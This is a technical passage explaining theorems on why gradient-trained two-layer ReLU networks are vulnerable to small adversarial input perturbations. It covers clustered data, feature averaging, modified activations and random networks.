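For a linear classifier w·x, the same problem produces the most robust solution, because an example with margin 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary and the shortest w maximizes this distance. In a depth-2 network, the length of the parameters does not measure this distance. The table compares three networks that output exactly ±1 on the 3,000 orthogonal examples. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight can change the length of the parameters but not the function, so the table gives the smallest length that such rescaling permits for each network.

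| Network | Neurons | Squared length of θ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with negative biases | 3,000 | 6,001 | 50 |
| One neuron per example, without biases | 3,000 | 60 | 2.6 |
| One neuron per class, without biases | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The negative biases that make the first network robust also account for nearly all of the length of its parameter vector. Sharing one neuron among the 1,500 examples of a class shortens the vector again but reduces the radius further. The third network is about as fragile as the best linear classifier on these data, whose radius is also 1.8.

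Gradient flow may stop at a poor stationary point, so comparing lengths does not prove where it stops. Vardi and colleagues therefore show that every stationary point is fragile.

### Why many small contributions add up

At a stationary point, the incoming weights and the bias of neuron j satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ(λ₁y₁s₁ⱼx₁ + … + λ_Ny_Ns_Nⱼx_N) and bⱼ = vⱼ(λ₁y₁s₁ⱼ + … + λ_Ny_Ns_Nⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active at example i, 0 if it is inactive, and some number between 0 and 1 if the example lies on the neuron's boundary. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is 0 unless example i has a margin of exactly 1.

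The hand-built network does not satisfy these conditions. For a positive example in the orthogonal dataset, its neuron has the weight vector 2xⱼ/d, so the coefficient of xⱼ is 2/d. The second formula then requires a bias of +2/d, but the neuron's bias is −1. Rescaling the neuron does not help, because it leaves the ratio of the bias to the coefficient unchanged.

Now let u = y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N and consider a neuron with a positive output weight. In the product wⱼ·u, each example i contributes its coefficient times xᵢ·xᵢ = d, plus cross terms that are at most Np in total size. The condition on N makes Np smaller than d, so

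wⱼ·u ≥ vⱼ(d − Np)(λ₁s₁ⱼ + … + λ_Ns_Nⱼ) ≥ 0.

Neurons with negative output weights satisfy the reverse inequality. Moving from a positive example in the direction −u therefore never raises the input of a positive neuron, and it raises the input of every negative neuron with nonzero weight. Each change may be tiny, but all of them lower the output.

The labels determine how large the total effect is. The network must output −1 at each of the cN or more negative examples, and only neurons with negative output weights can supply this. With orthogonal inputs, almost all of what they supply at example i comes from the coefficients of xᵢ itself, multiplied by d + 1. So these coefficients, weighted by the output weights and added over the negative neurons, must come to roughly 1/(d + 1) for each negative example and cN/(d + 1) in total. Moving by −ηu then lowers the output by about ηcN. Since u has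 length √(Nd), the output falls by about

c√(N/d)

per unit of distance, once the negative neurons are active. In the example this slope is 0.27. Near an example, the hand-built network has a slope of only 0.02, because a single neuron is active there.

Some negative neurons may be inactive at a positive example, and raising their inputs then has no effect until those inputs exceed zero. The stationarity conditions limit how far below zero the inputs can be, and in the example above a first step of length 0.55 along −u is enough to activate all of these neurons. A second step then lowers the output at the rate just described. At a slope of 0.27, lowering the output from 1 to 0 would take a step of length 3.7, and the allowance for the biases raises this to 4.2. The two steps together have the length of 4.7 given above.

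The argument also depends on every example having a margin of exactly 1, which Vardi and colleagues derive from the bound on N. If some example had a larger margin, its multiplier would be zero, and the other examples would have to produce its output through their weak correlations with it. Their multipliers would then have to be so large that an example with a positive multiplier would also have a margin above 1. This is a contradiction, because a positive multiplier requires a margin of exactly 1.

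### How many examples the theorem allows

For orthogonal inputs, N can be about d/3. Random inputs are more correlated, so the theorem allows only about √d/log d of them. In 10,000 dimensions, the largest inner product among a dozen random inputs is typically around 250, which limits the theorem to about a dozen examples. With N = 12 and balanced classes, the bound on the perturbation's length, √(d/(c²N)), is 58 even before the constant is included. This exceeds the radius of about 25 that the robust construction guarantees, so the theorem does not separate the two networks at this size. It separates them only for larger d, because the perturbation's length grows as about d^(1/4), up to logarithms, while the robust radius grows as √d.

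A corollary drops the limit on N and restricts only the examples whose margin is exactly 1. The rest of the dataset can be any size and contain clusters. But it is hard to know in advance how many examples will lie on the margin, and in the experiments nearly all the examples did.

Those experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks of width 1,000 on random inputs with random labels. The input dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the number of examples N ranged from √d to d^1.5, or about 31,600 at d = 1,000. Because the theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training, they kept increasing the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. They counted an example as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest output.

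With N = √d, all the examples were on the margin, and with the larger datasets, at least 92% were. In every setting, a single vector much shorter than √d, in the direction of the theorem's perturbation, changed the predicted class of every example on the margin. With N = d, the perturbation required was almost the same for networks of 100 to 8,000 neurons.

The widest of these networks had at least eight neurons per example, more than the robust construction needs, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why they were not robust. The comparison is weaker for the largest datasets, because a network of width 1,000 has far fewer neurons than there are examples (31,600), and the construction does not guarantee a robust network of that width.

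### Clustered data and fresh inputs

Frei and colleagues remove the limit on N by using clustered data. The K cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_K are nearly orthogonal and have norm √d, and each cluster has one label. An input is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s ≤ 1 in each coordinate, and K must not be too large.

Once the training set has at least K·ln²(d) examples, enough to include every cluster, the stationary points of the margin problem with high probability classify almost all fresh inputs correctly, however many more parameters than examples the network has, but a single vector changes the prediction for almost all fresh inputs. This vector lies along the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label, and has length O(√(d/(c²K))), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A hand-built network with one neuron per cluster withstands changes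 of length √d/8.

The length of the perturbation now depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of examples, so adding data does not change it. The theorem does put an upper limit on N, but that limit grows faster than any power of d. If the noise shrinks to zero, every example lies at its cluster's centre, and the result reduces to the earlier theorem about training examples.

The training set contains enough information for a robust classifier, but gradient flow on a depth-2 ReLU network does not find one. When s = 1/√d, each cluster fits in a ball of constant radius, and different clusters are a distance of order √d apart. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is therefore robust on new inputs to perturbations of size up to order √d.

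The explicit conditions are strict. With s = 1 and exactly orthogonal centres, two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. With s = 1/√d, 10,000 dimensions allow 26 clusters. In that case √(d/(c²K)) is 39 with balanced labels, and the guaranteed robust radius is 12.5. As with random training inputs, the theorem describes how the two radii grow apart but does not prove a gap at these sizes.

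### Neurons that learn the average of a class

The stationarity conditions show that the trained network is fragile but not which function it computes. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that a ReLU network trained from very small initial weights approaches a particular function of two neurons, up to a constant factor:

f(x) = σ(m₊·x) − σ(m₋·x),

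where m₊ is the sum of the positive cluster centres and m₋ the sum of the negative ones. With orthogonal centres of norm √d and little noise, they prove that the critical radius of this function is √(d/K). (They use centres of norm 1, where it is 1/√K.) For 3,000 clusters in 10,000 dimensions this is 1.8, the figure for the two-neuron network in the table.

*Feature Averaging* proves the conjecture for ReLU networks in a slightly different setting, where only the hidden layer is trained and the output weights stay fixed at equal positive and negative values. It analyzes gradient descent with finite steps rather than the end point of gradient flow. After a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, every positive neuron points almost exactly along m₊ and every negative neuron along m₋. The network then classifies nearly all fresh inputs correctly, but its accuracy under perturbations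 of order √(d/K) is nearly zero.

This result is more informative for practice than a statement about the limit, because convergence to a stationary point can be extremely slow, with an error that shrinks only like the inverse of the logarithm of the training time. But it relies on more assumptions. The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for any starting point from which training fits the data, while this one needs small initial weights, exactly orthogonal centres and a dimension of at least order K¹⁰. Ten clusters would require 10 billion dimensions, ignoring constants. The same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, so the assumption about dimension seems far stronger than necessary.

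### Labels that separate the clusters

If averaging within a class causes the fragility, training with labels that distinguish the clusters should remove it. *Feature Averaging* proves that it does for a depth-2 network trained to predict which of the K clusters an input belongs to. Each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre. Summing the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

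Training with the finer labels does not by itself guarantee robustness. If the neuron for each cluster points along that cluster's centre plus the sum of all centres in its class, the network also predicts the clusters correctly and has loss exponentially small in d, but perturbations of order √(d/K) can fool it. The robustness therefore depends on which low-loss solution gradient descent reaches. The same tendency of gradient descent that reduces robustness with two labels improves it with K labels.

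In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some networks learned all ten classes and others learned only two groups of five. On the two-group task, the networks that had learned ten classes stayed more accurate under attack as the perturbations grew. The theorem may explain this, but image classes are not orthogonal clusters, and ten labels also give the network more information in other ways.

### An activation that favours single clusters

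Min and Vidal keep the two labels and change the activation. A neuron with weight vector w outputs

σ(w·x)^q / ‖w‖^(q−1)

for some q ≥ 1. With q = 1 this is the ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger q multiplies the ReLU's output by the (q − 1)-th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs that are not well aligned with it.

This affects training from its earliest stage, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. Each cluster centre with a positive label pulls an active positive neuron towards itself, with a strength proportional to the cosine of the angle between them raised to the power q − 1. Suppose the cosines for two such centres are 0.6 and 0.3. With q = 1, both pull equally hard, and the neuron drifts towards their average. With q = 3, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard, and the neuron tends to turn towards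 it alone.

If every neuron ends up aligned with one centre, the network computes the sum of the terms yₖσ(μₖ·x)^q. Min and Vidal prove that for q ≥ 2 its critical radius is √(d/2) in the scale used here, which is half the distance between two centres and hence the largest possible. A power of at least 2 prevents small changes from adding up. Suppose an attacker starts at a positive centre, with all centres scaled to length 1, and spreads a change of length t evenly over the directions of M negative centres. The component along each direction rises by t/√M. The negative terms then add up to t√M if q = 1, which grows with M, but only to t² if q = 2, regardless of M.

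Min and Vidal (2024) prove only part of the claim that training finds this network. They show that when the training data consist only of the cluster centres, a positive neuron close to the class average turns towards it early in training if q = 1 and away from it if q ≥ 3. They also trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The neurons that mattered pointed along the two class averages when q = 1 and along the ten centres when q = 3.

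In telling odd from even MNIST digits, larger values of q also made networks more robust and slightly more accurate on unchanged images. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. A very large q would prevent training, because almost every neuron would output nearly zero on almost every input.

Depth-2 ReLU networks with negative biases can already be robust on these clusters, so the new activation matters only because it changes which solution training tends to find.

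### Networks with random weights

ReLU networks can be fragile even before training. Take a depth-2 network whose k hidden weight vectors have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, and whose output weights are 1/√k or −1/√k at random. At an input of norm √d, the input to each hidden neuron has variance 1, and about half the neurons are active. The output is typically about 0.7 in absolute value, and the gradient has norm about 0.7. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output, should therefore bring the output to 0. That distance is only about 1/√d of the input's norm.

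This estimate assumes that the gradient stays nearly constant during the step. It does when k and d are large, because the step changes each neuron's input by only about 1/√k + 1/√d, and few neurons are that close to their boundary. For d = 10,000, a change of 1% of the input's length is typically enough.

Three papers prove this under different conditions on the architecture. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU networks suffer from ℓ2 adversarial perturbations*, allow several layers, but each must be much narrower than the one before. At depth 2, this means far fewer neurons than input dimensions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, remove this restriction for depth-2 networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial examples in multi-layer random ReLU networks*,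 cover a large family of deeper networks whose layers need not shrink, provided the depth stays constant as the widths grow.

Some limit on depth is unavoidable. In very wide random ReLU layers without biases, the cosine between the signals from two inputs rises from layer to layer. Two orthogonal inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and more than 0.99 after a hundred. At that depth the network gives opposite signs to only about 3% of such pairs. An input may then have no nearby input with the other sign, but only because the network is nearly constant, which makes this robustness useless.

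Vardi and colleagues point out that trained networks are not random, so results about random networks do not prove that trained ones are fragile. Their own theorem holds for every starting point that leads to zero loss, so a network's fragility before training does not explain its fragility afterward.

### Width and depth in training

For depth-2 networks trained to the end by gradient flow, width does not change the order of the perturbation. Dohmatob reaches a related conclusion for networks that stay close to their random starting point. In this setting, called the neural tangent regime, a very wide network can fit its data while each weight barely moves. It then behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights.

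Dohmatob proves that when such models of infinite width fit N examples with noisy labels on the unit sphere in d > N dimensions, their root mean square gradient is at least of order √N, up to logarithms. If the output is of order 1, this slope suggests that changing the input by about 1/√N, or √(d/N) on the sphere of radius √d, can noticeably change the output. Vardi and colleagues find perturbations of the same scale, although their theorem describes a different kind of training. Infinite width therefore does not give these models the smooth solution that N neurons can express.

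At finite width, with k and d of similar size, the lower bound in the tangent regime is √(N/k), the same expression as in the conjectured law of robustness. This allows wider networks to be smoother, whereas the bound stays at √N for networks whose hidden weights are random and not trained.

These questions are harder for deeper networks. The convergence result for gradient flow covers ReLU networks of any depth, as long as multiplying all parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Biases in later layers break this condition. Even without such biases, the proof by Vardi and colleagues relies on every hidden neuron's weight vector being a weighted sum of training inputs. At depth 3 this is still true of the first hidden layer, but neurons in the second combine the first layer's outputs, which respond differently to the same perturbation in different regions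 of input space. Vardi and colleagues left the extension open.
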